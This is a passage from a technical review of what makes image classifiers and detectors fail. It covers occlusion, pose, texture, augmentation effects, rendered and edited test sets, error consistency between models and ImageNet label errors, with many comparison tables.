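The reversal is a reason to be cautious about any ranking of factors. Unusual context can mean a car on a lawn or a car under water, and a test set with more extreme examples will make the factor look harder. Zhao and colleagues inferred from the small loss on context in the first paper that the classifier didn't depend much on an object's surroundings. The second table contradicts this, although the text of the second paper repeats the earlier conclusion that weather affects classifiers most.

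The evidence on occlusion is clearer. Accuracy fell by 25.4 points according to the paper's table (its text gives 15.4), more than for any other factor. The occluded images came from the same source as the ordinary ones, so a change of source can't explain the loss. But the occlusion was severe, covering about half of the object, and a pasted cut-out may confuse a network in ways that a real hand or fence does not. The result shows that heavy occlusion is hard for a ResNet-50, but it doesn't measure the effect of the milder occlusion in most photographs.

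Combining factors lowered accuracy more than their separate effects would suggest. In the second version, accuracy fell by 7.8 points for images with unusual pose, 18.8 for those with unusual context, and 40.4 for those with both. If the two separate gaps added up on the probit scale, accuracy on images with both would have been about 54%, but it was 43.5%. These images may also have been more extreme in each factor. Still, pose seems to reduce accuracy only a little by itself and much more alongside another factor. Labels that keep only the top factor for each image would miss this.

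### Other architectures, augmentation and 3D object models

Zhao and colleagues tested whether other networks had the same difficulties. MobileNetV3, a smaller convolutional network, was 4 to 7 points less accurate than the ResNet-50 on every test set, but its factors ranked in the same order. Swin-T, a small vision transformer, did slightly better than the ResNet-50 on ordinary images and lost about as much accuracy on each factor. The researchers found no advantage for transformers on unusual images, which agrees with Vishniakov and colleagues' results for matched models. However, Zhao and colleagues did not test any CLIP or self-supervised models.

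The task mattered more than the architecture. In the first version, context was the easiest factor for the classifier but by far the hardest for Faster R-CNN, which has to find objects as well as name them. Its detection score fell from 72.6 on ordinary images to 35.6 on images with unusual context. For classification, the researchers had removed most of the surroundings by cropping each photograph to the object. A detector searches the whole picture, so unusual surroundings can cause it to make more errors.

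Data augmentation, which alters training images to make a model less sensitive to such changes, had uneven effects. In the second version, the PixMix method raised accuracy by 1.4 points on ordinary images and 4.1 points on weather images. The weather gain was about two points more than expected from the gain on ordinary images, based on the probit scale. The 1.8-point gain on context was no more than expected, and accuracy on shape, pose and texture hardly changed.

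Zhao and colleagues conclude that augmentation helps with appearance (texture, context and weather) but not with geometry (shape and pose). The texture results don't consistently support this. AugMix, which mixes several altered copies of an image, raised texture accuracy by 5.9 points in the first version and lowered it by 0.5 in the second. Only the benefit for weather is clear in both versions.

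Networks that represent an object's three-dimensional form did better on geometry, but mostly on a different task. One of them, NeMo, estimates the direction an object faces. The table compares how often NeMo and an ordinary ResNet-50 came within 30 degrees of the correct direction.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | NeMo |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 62.4% | 66.7% |
| Unusual shape | 43.5% | 51.7% |
| Unusual pose | 45.2% | 56.9% |
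| Unusual texture | 51.4% | 52.6% |
| Unusual context | 50.8% | 51.3% |
| Unusual weather | 49.5% | 49.8% |

NeMo also did better than the ResNet-50 on occluded objects. The ResNet-50 scored 41.6%, while NeMo's score is 62.2% in one of the paper's tables and 50.8% in another. The ResNet-50's scores in the table above are the same in both papers to one decimal place, so they probably come from the smaller first test set.

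A related network, RCNet, had to give both the class and the direction of each object. On occluded objects, it got both right 59.2% of the time, compared with 24.9% for a ResNet-50. A correct class with a wrong direction counts as a failure, so these figures don't show how much better RCNet is at recognising the object. Explicit 3D models are a promising approach to unusual poses and hidden parts, but these tests cover ten classes of rigid objects. It is much easier to give a network a 3D model of a car than of something that changes shape, such as a snake or a shirt.

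### Photographs of people

Two large test sets of photographs of people have labels similar to the ImageNet-X factors. *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023) assigns each of 49,551 people in 31,702 photographs to one of 52 classes, such as nurse or guitarist. Annotators also recorded the lighting on each person and how much of the person was visible. They marked about 11,000 people as dimly lit and 7,000 as only minimally visible. Groups this large would give much more reliable results than the 80 ImageNet-X images whose top factor is object blocking.

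The published results, however, are broken down by age, skin tone, hair and gender presentation, not by lighting or visibility. Their one comparison between model families covers the five classes in which each model's accuracy varied most with the person's apparent age. A ResNet and a vision transformer, both trained on ImageNet-21k, shared four of their five classes, while a CLIP model and the transformer shared three. The transformer's failures were slightly more like those of a convolutional network with the same training data than those of CLIP, but five classes are too few to support a firm conclusion.

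*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) introduces the other set, FHIBE, which contains 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people, used with their consent. It has labels for body pose, lighting, weather and distance from the camera. Each body also has 33 marked points, and the number of visible points gives a rough measure of occlusion.

Person detectors did better on lighter skin in FACET and on darker skin in FHIBE. Xiang and colleagues used the FHIBE labels to predict how well each detector would perform on each image. For Faster R-CNN, the number of visible body points was a significant predictor, and people with more visible points were easier to detect. Among people with many visible points, accuracy didn't differ significantly by skin tone. Looking only at this group leaves fewer images, which makes any difference harder to detect,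 but the result suggests that occlusion accounted for much of the apparent effect of skin tone in FHIBE.

Body poses such as lying down and interactions such as hugging were also related to detection accuracy. These results extend the evidence on occlusion to a new task and new photographs, but they cover few kinds of model, because all four detectors were trained on the same dataset (COCO) and built on a ResNet-50.

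FHIBE also reports the reliability of such labels, which the ImageNet-X paper doesn't. Three annotation companies each labelled the same 70 images several times. Agreement on attributes such as body pose and scene was above 80% within a company but only about 70% between companies. Factor labels in other sets may be similarly noisy, especially where only one person labelled each image.

*PoseBench*, the pose-retrieval test, covers the widest range of model families. In its occlusion results, DeiT III, a supervised transformer, lost almost no accuracy as more of the object was hidden, but its score had little room to fall because it was only 0.53 to 0.57 even with the object in full view. DINOv2 also held up well under occlusion, and it scored 0.74 on real images overall. An analysis that reported only the loss in accuracy would have made the two models look similarly robust.

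### Which factors are hard in which set

The table compares four image sets on which researchers tested classifiers. Rank 1 is the hardest factor. The ImageNet-X column gives the range of ranks from the analyses by top factor and by all ticks. The Dollar Street column gives CLIP's error ratio across all incomes where the paper reports one.

| Factor | ImageNet-X, rank of 16 | Dollar Street | OOD-CV, rank of 5 | OOD-CV-v2, rank of 6 |
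|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Texture | 1–2 | Hardest (1.88) | 4 | 3 |
| Occlusion | 3–6 | Second hardest (1.76) | – | 1 |
| Shape | 5–6 | Among the hardest for all models | 2 | 4 |
| Small objects | 8–9 | Third hardest (1.73) | – | – |
| Darker lighting | 8–9 | Hard in low-income homes | – | – |
| Background or context | 12–14 | Not among the hardest | 5 | 2 |
| Pose | 16 | Not among the hardest | 3 | 6 |
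| Weather | – | – | 1 | 5 |

Occlusion is among the most harmful factors wherever researchers tested it, but they tested different kinds and amounts of it. The ImageNet-X labels include slight occlusion by real objects and people, while the cut-outs in OOD-CV-v2 hide about half of the object. Agreement across such different methods is encouraging, but it doesn't give a common estimate of how harmful occlusion is.

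Texture is consistently hard in the two sets that use the ImageNet-X form and less so in OOD-CV, where the word covers a narrower range of cases. OOD-CV varies an object's surface while trying to keep its shape, pose and surroundings ordinary. In Dollar Street, an annotator can tick texture for a rough earthen floor in a dark room, or for an object that doesn't match its class label. A model may fail on such a picture for reasons other than texture.

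Pose and background look easy in ImageNet-X and Dollar Street partly because annotators ticked them often, even for trivial changes. The pose images in OOD-CV, by contrast, show objects from angles missing from the training set. The ResNet-50 made about 1.8 times as many mistakes on them as on ordinary images in the first version and 1.5 times as many in the second.

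## Experiments that change the training or the image

Because factors overlap in found photographs, a high error rate on images marked "texture" doesn't show that texture causes the failures. The rank correlations that Idrissi and colleagues report imply that nearly a quarter of these images are also marked "subcategory", compared with 7% of all images, so the failures could instead come from a rare breed or subtype.

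An experiment can separate these explanations by changing only one thing. Researchers have either trained the same network several times, altering the training images differently each time, or kept the network fixed and altered the test image.

### Cropping, colour jitter and blur

Idrissi and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 many times, changing only the random seed and the strength of one augmentation between runs. They trained for 80 epochs (passes through the training set) in every run, with the same optimiser, batch size and order of images. They then plotted the factors whose error ratios changed significantly.

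| Augmentation | What varied | Ratio improved | Ratio worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | The smallest share of the image that a crop may keep, from 100% (no cropping) to 8% (the usual setting) | Pose, partial view, pattern | Smaller, subcategory, background |
| Colour jitter | The likelihood and strength of changes to brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, along with greyscale and inverted bright tones | Colour, darker, larger | Pose |
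| Gaussian blur | The width of the blur, up to more than researchers normally use | Texture, subcategory, colour | Pose |

The intended gains are plausible because cropping exposes a network to partly visible objects during training, and blur removes surface detail that the network might otherwise rely on. Cropping may also explain the harm to small objects. It enlarges whatever it keeps, by up to 12.5 times in area according to Bouchacourt and colleagues, so objects look larger in training than in testing.

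The figure caption is ambiguous about cropping. It first says that cropping makes models less robust to small objects and background changes, but then says that models "become robust towards background and texture". Texture isn't among the six factors plotted for cropping. The main text doesn't settle which is right. Its passage on the cropping results names only subcategory as harmed, and the introduction lists pattern, background and texture as unrelated factors that cropping affects, without saying whether it helps or hurts. The table above follows the caption's first statement, which also fits the arithmetic better. The ratios have to average 1, and pose and background are the two largest groups, so when the pose ratio falls, the background ratio will usually rise.

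### Side effects that may be arithmetic

The plots show error ratios but not overall accuracy, which augmentation also changes. Bouchacourt and colleagues found that cropping raised the accuracy of a smaller network, ResNet-18, from 63.5% to 70.1%. A similar improvement in the ResNet-50 would have changed its ratios even if every factor had stayed equally hard relative to the rest.

The drift would explain much of the apparent harm. Judging by the axes of the plots, the subcategory ratio rose from about 1.8 to 2.0, and a fixed probit gap predicts a rise from 1.80 to 1.96. The ratio for small objects rose from about 1.4 to 1.6, and drift explains roughly a third of that rise. Yet with these accuracies, the error rate on small objects would have fallen from 51% to 48%, so the error ratio for a factor can get worse even as the model makes fewer mistakes on it.

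Partial view is the clearest real gain from cropping. Its ratio fell from about 1.4 to 1.0, although drift would have pushed it up.

The blur results are harder to trust. Training on heavily blurred pictures may well lower a network's accuracy on sharp ones, and lower accuracy moves all ratios towards 1. If overall accuracy fell from 75% to 50%, a texture ratio of 2.0 would fall to 1.5 and a pose ratio of 0.80 would rise to 0.87, even if the relative difficulty of each factor stayed the same. The plots show the same pattern: texture and subcategory improve, and pose gets worse. Without the factor accuracies, it is unclear whether blur made the network any better at recognising objects with unusual textures.

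The evidence for colour jitter is stronger. The ratio for darker images fell from about 1.6 to 1.2, and a loss of overall accuracy could explain that only if accuracy had dropped by about half. However, this result comes from only 123 photographs. The pose ratio rose by only a few hundredths, which a small loss of accuracy could explain.

Even the improvement on pose from cropping may have little to do with the object's angle. Bouchacourt and colleagues tested the parts of random cropping separately and found that random shifts of up to 30% alone raised ResNet-18's accuracy to 69.1%, close to the full gain. Crops of random size around the centre reached only 67.8%. Since the ImageNet-X pose label also covers an object's position in the frame, a network that tolerates shifts better should do better on pose images, even if it is no better at recognising a chair from above.

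### Augmentation that helps some classes and harms others

The right augmentation might also depend on the class. Idrissi and colleagues used their labels to find broad groups of classes in which the network was weak on the factors colour, darker or larger. They added colour jitter for the 402 classes in those groups and used only cropping for the rest. They plot the resulting error profile beside those of networks trained with cropping, colour jitter or both for every class, but give no numbers and don't say whether tailoring the augmentation helped.

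In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) trained 20 ResNet-50s at each cropping strength. Stronger cropping raised average accuracy but lowered accuracy on barn spiders from 68% to 46% and on academic gowns from 62% to 40%. For 4.5% of the classes, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that cropping had raised accuracy. The harm was less widespread in a small vision transformer (1.0% of classes) and a small ConvNeXt (0.1%).

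Balestriero and colleagues also cropped images before showing them to six pretrained networks. Some classes were still recognisable from 8% of the picture, while others became harder to recognise once about half of it was gone. The networks largely agreed on which classes these were. But when they stopped cropping the training images of the harmed classes, accuracy on those classes fell as much as before.

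*Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for why cropping training images can lower accuracy on some classes. A tight crop of a car may contain only a wheel, but its label is still "car". The network learns to predict "car" from a wheel, and accuracy on the "wheel" class falls. Leaving the wheel pictures uncropped doesn't help, because the misleading examples come from the car pictures. The researchers therefore cropped less heavily in the classes that the network wrongly predicted more often as cropping got stronger.

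| Cropping of training images | Accuracy on the 50 most harmed classes | Accuracy on all classes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Strong for every class | 53.9% | 76.8% |
| Mild for every class | 59.1% | 74.7% |
| None for the harmed classes, strong for the rest | 43.0% | 76.1% |
| Milder for 50 classes that attract wrong answers | 56.3% | 76.7% |

The last policy recovers almost half of the loss while barely lowering overall accuracy. Part of the gain may come from selection, because the researchers chose the classes and crop strengths using errors on the validation images. A similar change to just ten classes raised a small vision transformer's accuracy on its harmed classes from 52.3% to 55.5%.

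Some of the apparent harm came from counting correct answers as errors. When Kirichenko and colleagues accepted every class that was visible in an image, the average accuracy loss on the 50 most harmed classes fell from 5 points to 1. Accuracy on barn spiders was highest with the strongest cropping. Of the confusions that remained common in the affected non-animal classes, about 53% were between similar things, such as violins and cellos, and 10% were between unrelated things, such as bath towels and pillows.

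Later work found that other augmentations also affect classes unevenly. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) examines methods that blend two training images. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) tests a remedy on five datasets, measuring unevenness by the range of accuracy across classes.

These class effects complicate the ImageNet-X results because each factor group contains a different mix of classes. If many subcategory images come from closely related classes, cropping could raise their error ratio by making those classes harder to tell apart, even if the network handles unusual subtypes no worse than before.

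### Rendered objects with one change at a time

Changing the test image gives more direct evidence about what causes a failure. *PUG* (2023) introduces PUG-ImageNet, a set of 88,328 pictures rendered with a game engine from 724 object models in 151 ImageNet classes. The set varies only one factor at a time. The table gives the accuracy of four of the eleven vision models tested and the average of all eleven. Yaw turns an object as if on a turntable, pitch tips it forwards or backwards, and roll tips it sideways.

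| Factor varied | ResNet-50 | Swin | DINOv2 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Average of 11 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Object yaw | 38.0% | 56.9% | 47.5% | 51.8% | 44.4% |
| Camera yaw | 38.1% | 56.0% | 45.6% | 52.3% | 43.9% |
| Size | 35.7% | 52.9% | 43.1% | 50.6% | 41.0% |
| Camera pitch | 33.1% | 45.6% | 41.1% | 39.8% | 35.2% |
| Texture | 27.0% | 40.1% | 35.0% | 41.1% | 32.9% |
| Camera roll | 26.9% | 41.8% | 37.4% | 35.7% | 30.0% |
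| Background | 29.5% | 42.0% | 30.9% | 33.0% | 29.3% |
| Object pitch | 23.6% | 35.3% | 28.8% | 29.0% | 25.9% |
| Object roll | 22.9% | 34.2% | 28.5% | 26.4% | 24.3% |
| Light intensity | 13.6% | 19.1% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 8.5% |

The same models score between 62.9% and 85.8% on the ImageNet validation set, so even the easiest rendered pictures are hard for them. The object models vary a lot in quality, according to the dataset's documentation, and some may be hard to recognise from any angle. The differences between factors are therefore more informative than the low scores.

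Every model is less accurate when only the object's texture changes than when the object is turned. This supports the view that texture itself causes errors on ImageNet-X, because the object model stays the same and a rare breed or subtype can't explain the difference. But tipping the object sideways lowers accuracy more than changing its texture for all eleven models, which include convolutional, self-supervised and CLIP models, whereas on ImageNet-X texture is one of the two hardest factors and pose is the easiest.

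Every model scores lowest on light intensity in the rendered set, although darker images are only moderately hard on ImageNet-X. The rendered set has just seven light levels, and a few could cause most of the drop by making images nearly black or washed out, which is rare in photographs people upload.

Vishniakov and colleagues also tested their four matched models on PUG-ImageNet. The ConvNeXts outperformed the transformers on almost every factor, with both supervised and CLIP training, whereas the two architectures had looked very similar on ImageNet-X. Because the advantage extends to nearly all factors, it may reflect a general ability to handle rendered images more than a particular strength in pose or texture.

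### Edited photographs and CLIP

Editing real photographs avoids some of the problems of rendering. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 new settings, such as a beach or a living room. They then edited these pictures to change the viewpoint, scale, position or orientation. The resulting dataset, COVAR, has 396,000 images. The table shows zero-shot accuracy for three of the eighteen CLIP-type models they tested.

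| Edit | OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/16 | SigLIP 2 SO | CLIP ViT-H (DFN-5B, 378 pixels) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| New background only | 52.2% | 63.3% | 65.2% |
| Also mirrored left to right | 52.3% | 62.7% | 65.4% |
| Also shifted | 51.7% | 62.4% | 65.5% |
| Also cropped | 54.8% | 63.6% | 65.7% |
| Also rotated by up to 45 degrees | 42.6% | 58.6% | 61.7% |
| Also turned upside down | 35.2% | 53.0% | 55.0% |
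| Also made smaller | 25.0% | 36.9% | 39.3% |
| Also seen from a new viewpoint | 26.1% | 34.1% | 36.7% |

In Agarwal and colleagues' table, 12 of the 18 models score lower on changes in viewpoint than on changes in scale, although the researchers call scale the most challenging change. The best model by average accuracy loses 28.5 points when the viewpoint changes and 25.9 when the object shrinks.

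Neither figure measures how much such changes matter in ordinary photographs. The scale edits add surroundings to the picture, enlarging it by up to eight times. If that means eight times per side, a model with a 224-pixel input receives the original photograph as a patch 28 pixels wide. The new viewpoints come from a generative model, which makes up the sides of the object that the photograph doesn't show. A badly drawn rear view of a locomotive could cause a mistake that a real rear view would not.

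The new backgrounds alone lowered the accuracy of the smallest of these three models by about 24 points, which seems to conflict with the mild background ratios on ImageNet-X. To find out why the models failed, Agarwal and colleagues hid groups of image patches and measured how much the score for the predicted class dropped. They counted a mistake as background-driven if the most important patches lay mainly in the background. That was true of 15.6% of the mistakes on the new backgrounds and 9.1% of those on ordinary ImageNet images. Combined with the error rates, these shares account for only about 5 of the 24 lost points. The rest may come from editing that damaged the object or from backgrounds that made the object harder to see.

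For the same model, the share of mistakes driven by the background rose from 15.6% to 33.9% when the object shrank, but only to 16.8% when the viewpoint changed. Models seem to rely more on the surroundings when the object shows little detail. A new viewpoint causes mistakes mainly by changing how the object itself looks.

### Reducing one sensitivity and raising another

*Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (Sarkar, 2026) tested a model on controlled images and then retrained it to fix the weaknesses they revealed. The model had to mark which pixels belonged to which object in simple computer-generated scenes. Its 500 training scenes varied only in the objects' material, while the test scenes also varied in background, camera angle, occlusion, and the direction and intensity of the light.

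Sarkar measured the model's sensitivity to each factor with an F-statistic from analysis of variance. This is the variation in the model's loss between settings of the factor (for example, between camera angles) divided by the variation within each setting. Background complexity had by far the highest F-statistic. Sarkar then trained the model further on 100 targeted scenes and 200 pairs of scenes. Each pair showed the same objects with one distracting factor changed, and the training penalized the model for representing the two scenes differently.

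| Factor | F before | F after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Background complexity | 89.8 | 9.8 |
| Light intensity | 10.3 | 97.6 |
| Camera angle | 2.2 | 134.5 |
| Occlusion | 5.9 | 2.6 |
| Light direction | 5.8 | 1.8 |

Sarkar calls this sensitivity transfer and suggests that the network reused capacity freed from one distracting cue to represent others. The F-statistic for camera angle rose from 2.2 to 134.5, but the segmentation score (the overlap between predicted and true areas, where 1 is perfect) also rose, from 0.948 to 0.998, so hardly any mistakes remained. Like the error ratio, the F-statistic measures how mistakes are distributed, not how many there are, so its rise doesn't mean that the camera angle caused more mistakes. When a model makes few mistakes, even small differences between camera angles can produce a large F-statistic.

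The penalty also wasn't needed, since training on the same targeted data without it gave a score of 0.9995. In a second test, on classifying simple shapes, targeted data raised accuracy from 49.9% to 79.0% without the penalty and to 75.1% with it. Two versions that sampled all the factors at random reached 82.4% and 85.1%, but they drew from the full range of variation, which the targeted method had to find.

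*PUG* also reports a benefit from varied training data. A ResNet-50 trained on rendered animals in 50 settings recognised 80% of the animals in 14 new settings. When trained on only 30 settings, it did much worse on new ones. Adding variety looks more promising than penalising one sensitivity at a time, at least in these artificial scenes.

### Why pose looks harmless on ImageNet-X

Pose has the lowest error ratio on ImageNet-X, but when researchers vary it deliberately, it is often among the most harmful factors. Camera elevation strongly affected all 20 models in Galella and colleagues' study. Tipped objects and new viewpoints caused large losses in PUG-ImageNet and COVAR.

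Much of the conflict comes from the breadth of the pose label, which covers many changes that the experiments suggest are easy for models. Mirroring a COVAR picture never lowered a model's score by more than 1.4 points, and shifting it never lowered the score by more than 2. In PUG-ImageNet, models scored higher when the object was turned or the camera moved around it than under any other change.

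The range of poses that people photograph probably explains much of the rest. Most objects are upright in photographs, whether seen from the front or the side. Crowd workers also had to confirm that each ImageNet picture contained its class, which may have removed some views that were hard for people to recognize. Networks learn from the same kind of pictures, and Bouchacourt and colleagues found that training made them more tolerant of shifts but less tolerant of rotation within the picture.

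Some hard poses could still be hidden in the large pose group. Suppose 5% of its 15,031 top-factor images show truly unusual angles, and a model fails on them twice as often as on an average image. The group's ratio would still be 0.80 if the other 95% had a ratio of 0.74. The hard images would number about 750, more than the whole shape group.

The controlled tests, by contrast, probably exaggerate the problem. They use extreme angles more often than photographers do, and rendering or generating the images adds other difficulties. But Zhao and colleagues used real photographs in OOD-CV, and their ResNet-50 still made more mistakes on unfamiliar poses. So unusual poses do seem to cause failures, and the ImageNet-X ratio is low mainly because few of the images marked for pose show unusual ones.

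Researchers could check this more directly by using the annotators' descriptions to separate "top-view" and "low-angle" images from "facing-left" ones, then calculating an error ratio for each group. If the conflict arises mainly because the label is broad, the ratio should be clearly higher for the first group.

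## How far label errors explain the shared failures

When many models fail on the same photograph, the object may be hard to recognise, or the official class may be wrong. The totals in the factor surveys can't separate these two cases or show whether different models fail on the same photographs.

### Agreement on single images

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure of such overlap called error consistency. It compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen if their mistakes were unrelated:

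expected agreement = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same images.

The hypothetical classifiers A and B each get 80% of 1,000 photographs right, but A is weak on occluded objects and B on odd poses. Unrelated models with this accuracy would agree (both right or both wrong) on 68% of the images. A and B can share at most 140 of their 200 mistakes (100 on ordinary pictures, 20 on occluded objects and 20 on odd poses). Each then has 60 mistakes of its own, so they agree on 88% of the images, and their error consistency is (0.88 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.63. Two models can therefore agree quite closely image by image and still have very different error profiles.

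Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen convolutional networks with ten human observers on outline drawings, silhouettes and pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture. On all three kinds of picture, the networks agreed with one another more than the people did. Agreement between networks and people was close to zero on the outlines and the mixed pictures. Wrong labels can't explain much of this, because the pictures were made from clean photographs of objects on white backgrounds and had only 16 broad classes. So convolutional networks share some weaknesses that people lack, at least on artificial pictures.

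Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, studied ordinary ImageNet photographs. They trained a ResNet-18 repeatedly, changing one thing each time, such as the optimiser, the order of the data or the architecture. Error consistency with the original network was around 0.7 in every case. Changing the architecture affected consistency hardly more than random variation in the hardware did. Mania and Sra's figures for older ImageNet models correspond to an error consistency of 0.67.

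They then compared eleven very different models, including a vision transformer, SimCLR and CLIP. At least ten of the eleven were right on 46.0% of the validation images, which the researchers call "trivial", and at least ten were wrong on 11.5%, which they call "impossible". When they removed both groups, the error consistency of many pairs fell almost to zero. They concluded that the very easy and very hard images had hidden real differences between models. Part of the drop is automatic, though, because the researchers used the models' answers to choose which images to remove. With only two models, removing every image that both got right or both got wrong would leave only disagreements.

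### What the impossible images have in common

People can often tell which images models will fail on. In a study by Meding and colleagues, observers who were shown one trivial and one impossible image picked out the easier one 81% of the time. Eight observers then described 100 images of each kind, plus 100 in between. Average model accuracy was 64% on images with a clear main object and 37% on those without one. It was 61% on objects shown normally and 34% on those shown very oddly.

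Meding and colleagues wrote that label errors amplify the split between trivial and impossible images but don't cause it. Their own sample suggests that label errors matter a good deal. Before analysing the descriptions, they removed images with known label errors and cut all three groups to 57 images each. The impossible group had presumably shrunk most, in which case 43 of its 100 images had wrong labels.

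Guo measured this directly with 103 public classifiers and ReImageNet, the new validation labels that Volkov and colleagues published in August 2026. Guo's "failure screen" keeps an image only if every model in a chosen group has a top answer that differs from the official class. Guo then counts how many of the kept images have a wrong official label, excluding the 2% of images on which the ReImageNet annotators were unsure.

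A single ResNet-50 fails on about a quarter of the validation images, and 28% of those have a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. The 66 supervised classifiers in Guo's main group all fail on 1,892 images. Of the 1,833 with a definite annotation, 61% have a wrong label. Another 26% have a correct label but show several labelled objects, so a model may have named a different one. In 11%, or 204 images, the label is correct and there is a single labelled object, which none of the 66 models named. On the remaining 2%, some model probably gave the other name of a duplicated class.

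The models can be wrong even when the label is also wrong. On 29% of these images, none of the 66 models named any class that the annotators found in the picture. Some of the pictures contain no ImageNet class.

Guo's findings on label errors seem to conflict with those of Meding and colleagues because the two studies looked at different sets of images. Meding and colleagues' impossible images make up 11.5% of the validation set, while Guo's 1,892 images make up 3.8%. When Guo used only four models, 10.8% of the images remained and 41% of those had wrong labels, close to the 43 in 100 in Meding and colleagues' sample. So most of the images that ten or eleven varied models miss have a correct label, but most of those that 66 models miss do not.

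### Other model families

Guo also tested whether the result holds outside supervised classifiers. Requiring more supervised models to fail on an image left fewer images, and each time that number halved, the share of wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.34. Guo fitted a curve to this relationship and used it, unchanged, to predict the share of wrong labels among images missed by a family of 22 zero-shot CLIP-type models and a family of 14 models pretrained on very large collections. The predictions were off by 2.4 percentage points on average for each family, while the better of two simple baselines was off by 29 points for the first family and 39 for the second.

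Wrong labels are about as common among the failures that CLIP models share as among equally rare shared failures of supervised models. Adding more model families to a survey doesn't solve the problem of wrong labels, because researchers score every family against the same official classes. Using more accurate models makes the problem worse, since wrong labels account for 18% of AlexNet's mistakes but 42% of those made by the most accurate supervised classifier in Guo's main group.

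Some correctly labelled photographs are hard for several families of models. At least 50 of the 66 supervised models fail on each of 5,735 validation images. For 444 of these images, the official class is the only label in both ReImageNet and an earlier relabelling called ReaL. Guo tested the 36 models from the other two families on these 444 images. These models were not used to select the images, yet they averaged 44% accuracy, compared with 79% on the whole validation set.

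### How far to trust the new labels

The two relabellings often disagree about which official labels are wrong. For ReaL, which dates from 2020, raters accepted or rejected classes that a set of models had proposed. By Guo's count, 3,008 official labels are wrong according to both relabellings, 2,402 only according to ReImageNet and 4,448 only according to ReaL. The two agree on 86% of the images, but because most labels are right, two unrelated judges who rejected labels at these rates would agree on 77%. The formula for error consistency gives 0.39, well below the 0.7 that Meding and colleagues found between neural networks.

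For ReImageNet, Volkov and colleagues had seven annotators work through groups of related classes and draw a box around each noticeable object from an ImageNet class. The annotators found no such object in 3.8% of the images. When they weren't sure of an animal, they could look up the species on iNaturalist or trace the photograph to its source. One snake officially labeled "Saharan horned viper" was a sidewinder, photographed by a biologist in Utah.

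Two features of this process could make label errors seem more common among the shared failures than they are. The annotators could see model predictions while they worked, which may have biased them towards the models' answers. They also left out objects that people would notice only after a search, so they may not have boxed the official object when it was small or occluded. Guo's rule would then count a correct label as wrong.

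ReaL also depends on model proposals, but its raters judged particular classes and didn't have to notice the objects without help. With ReaL as the reference, 69% of the images that all 66 models miss have a wrong label. The exact share is uncertain, but it is well over half under both relabellings.

### ReImageNet's attributes and the sixteen factors

Volkov and colleagues also gave objects five optional attributes: rendition (a toy, drawing or other imitation), crowd (five or more objects of the same class), reflection, text-recognition (the viewer has to read text to identify the object) and dominant (the viewer notices the object immediately).

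In ReImageNet, only rendition comes close to one of the sixteen ImageNet-X factors, style. Style describes the whole image, such as a sketch, while rendition describes the object and so includes an ordinary photograph of a toy gun. Crowd partly overlaps with multiple objects, but an ImageNet-X annotator would tick multiple objects for a single additional object of any kind. ReImageNet has nothing that corresponds to pose, texture, shape or occlusion, so it can't replace the ImageNet-X labels.

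The attributes give some results for recent models that have no published ImageNet-X profile. The table shows error ratios calculated from Volkov and colleagues' accuracies on single-label images. A ratio of 1 means that the error rate equals the model's average on single-label images, measured against the new labels.

| Model | Rendition (410 images) | Text (284) | Crowd (1,931) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
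| EfficientNetV2 | 1.87 | 1.60 | 0.88 |
| DINOv3 | 1.66 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| EVA-02 | 1.50 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| SigLIP2-g | 1.37 | 0.38 | 1.04 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.10 | 0.57 | 1.00 |

The rendition ratios are uncertain by 0.2 to 0.4, so GPT-5.4 may have no special weakness on toys and drawings, though the other four models clearly do. But on ImageNet-X, style is among the easiest factors when researchers use every tick. This is probably because the definitions differ. The style group includes images such as sepia photographs, which are much easier to recognise than a toy version of the object.

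The text results show that a factor's difficulty can depend on the model family. EfficientNetV2 fails more often than average on objects that people identify by reading, while SigLIP2-g fails on them less than half as often as it does on average. Volkov and colleagues suggest that training on images together with language teaches models to use visible text. None of the sixteen ImageNet-X factors covers text, so surveys that use them couldn't have found this difference.

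### The factor order under corrected labels

Idrissi and colleagues knew that some official labels were wrong, and they used ReaL to check how often. They scored the official labels as if a model had produced them and plotted the accuracy for each factor. The official labels were least accurate on the same factors as the models, and they were about as accurate as the best models on each factor. Idrissi and colleagues call this a potential explanation for the models' weaknesses.

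They also scored the models themselves against ReaL, which counts an answer as right if raters accepted that class for the image. The table compares the two rankings by top factor, with 1 as the hardest. It follows the order of the panels in two of their charts, which appear to run from hardest to easiest. (The ranking by error ratio differs slightly from the one under official labels here.)

| Factor | Official labels | ReaL labels | Images |
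|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Subcategory | 1 | 2 | 586 |
| Texture | 2 | 1 | 283 |
| Object blocking | 3 | 12 | 80 |
| Multiple objects | 4 | 8 | 41 |
| Shape | 5 | 3 | 675 |
| Style | 6 | 5 | 44 |
| Smaller | 7 | 9 | 1,449 |
| Person blocking | 8 | 4 | 60 |
| Darker | 9 | 10 | 123 |
| Larger | 10 | 6 | 151 |
| Colour | 11 | 11 | 6,138 |
| Background | 12 | 13 | 14,743 |
| Partial view | 13 | 7 | 640 |
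| Brighter | 14 | 16 | 45 |
| Pattern | 15 | 14 | 5,938 |
| Pose | 16 | 15 | 15,031 |

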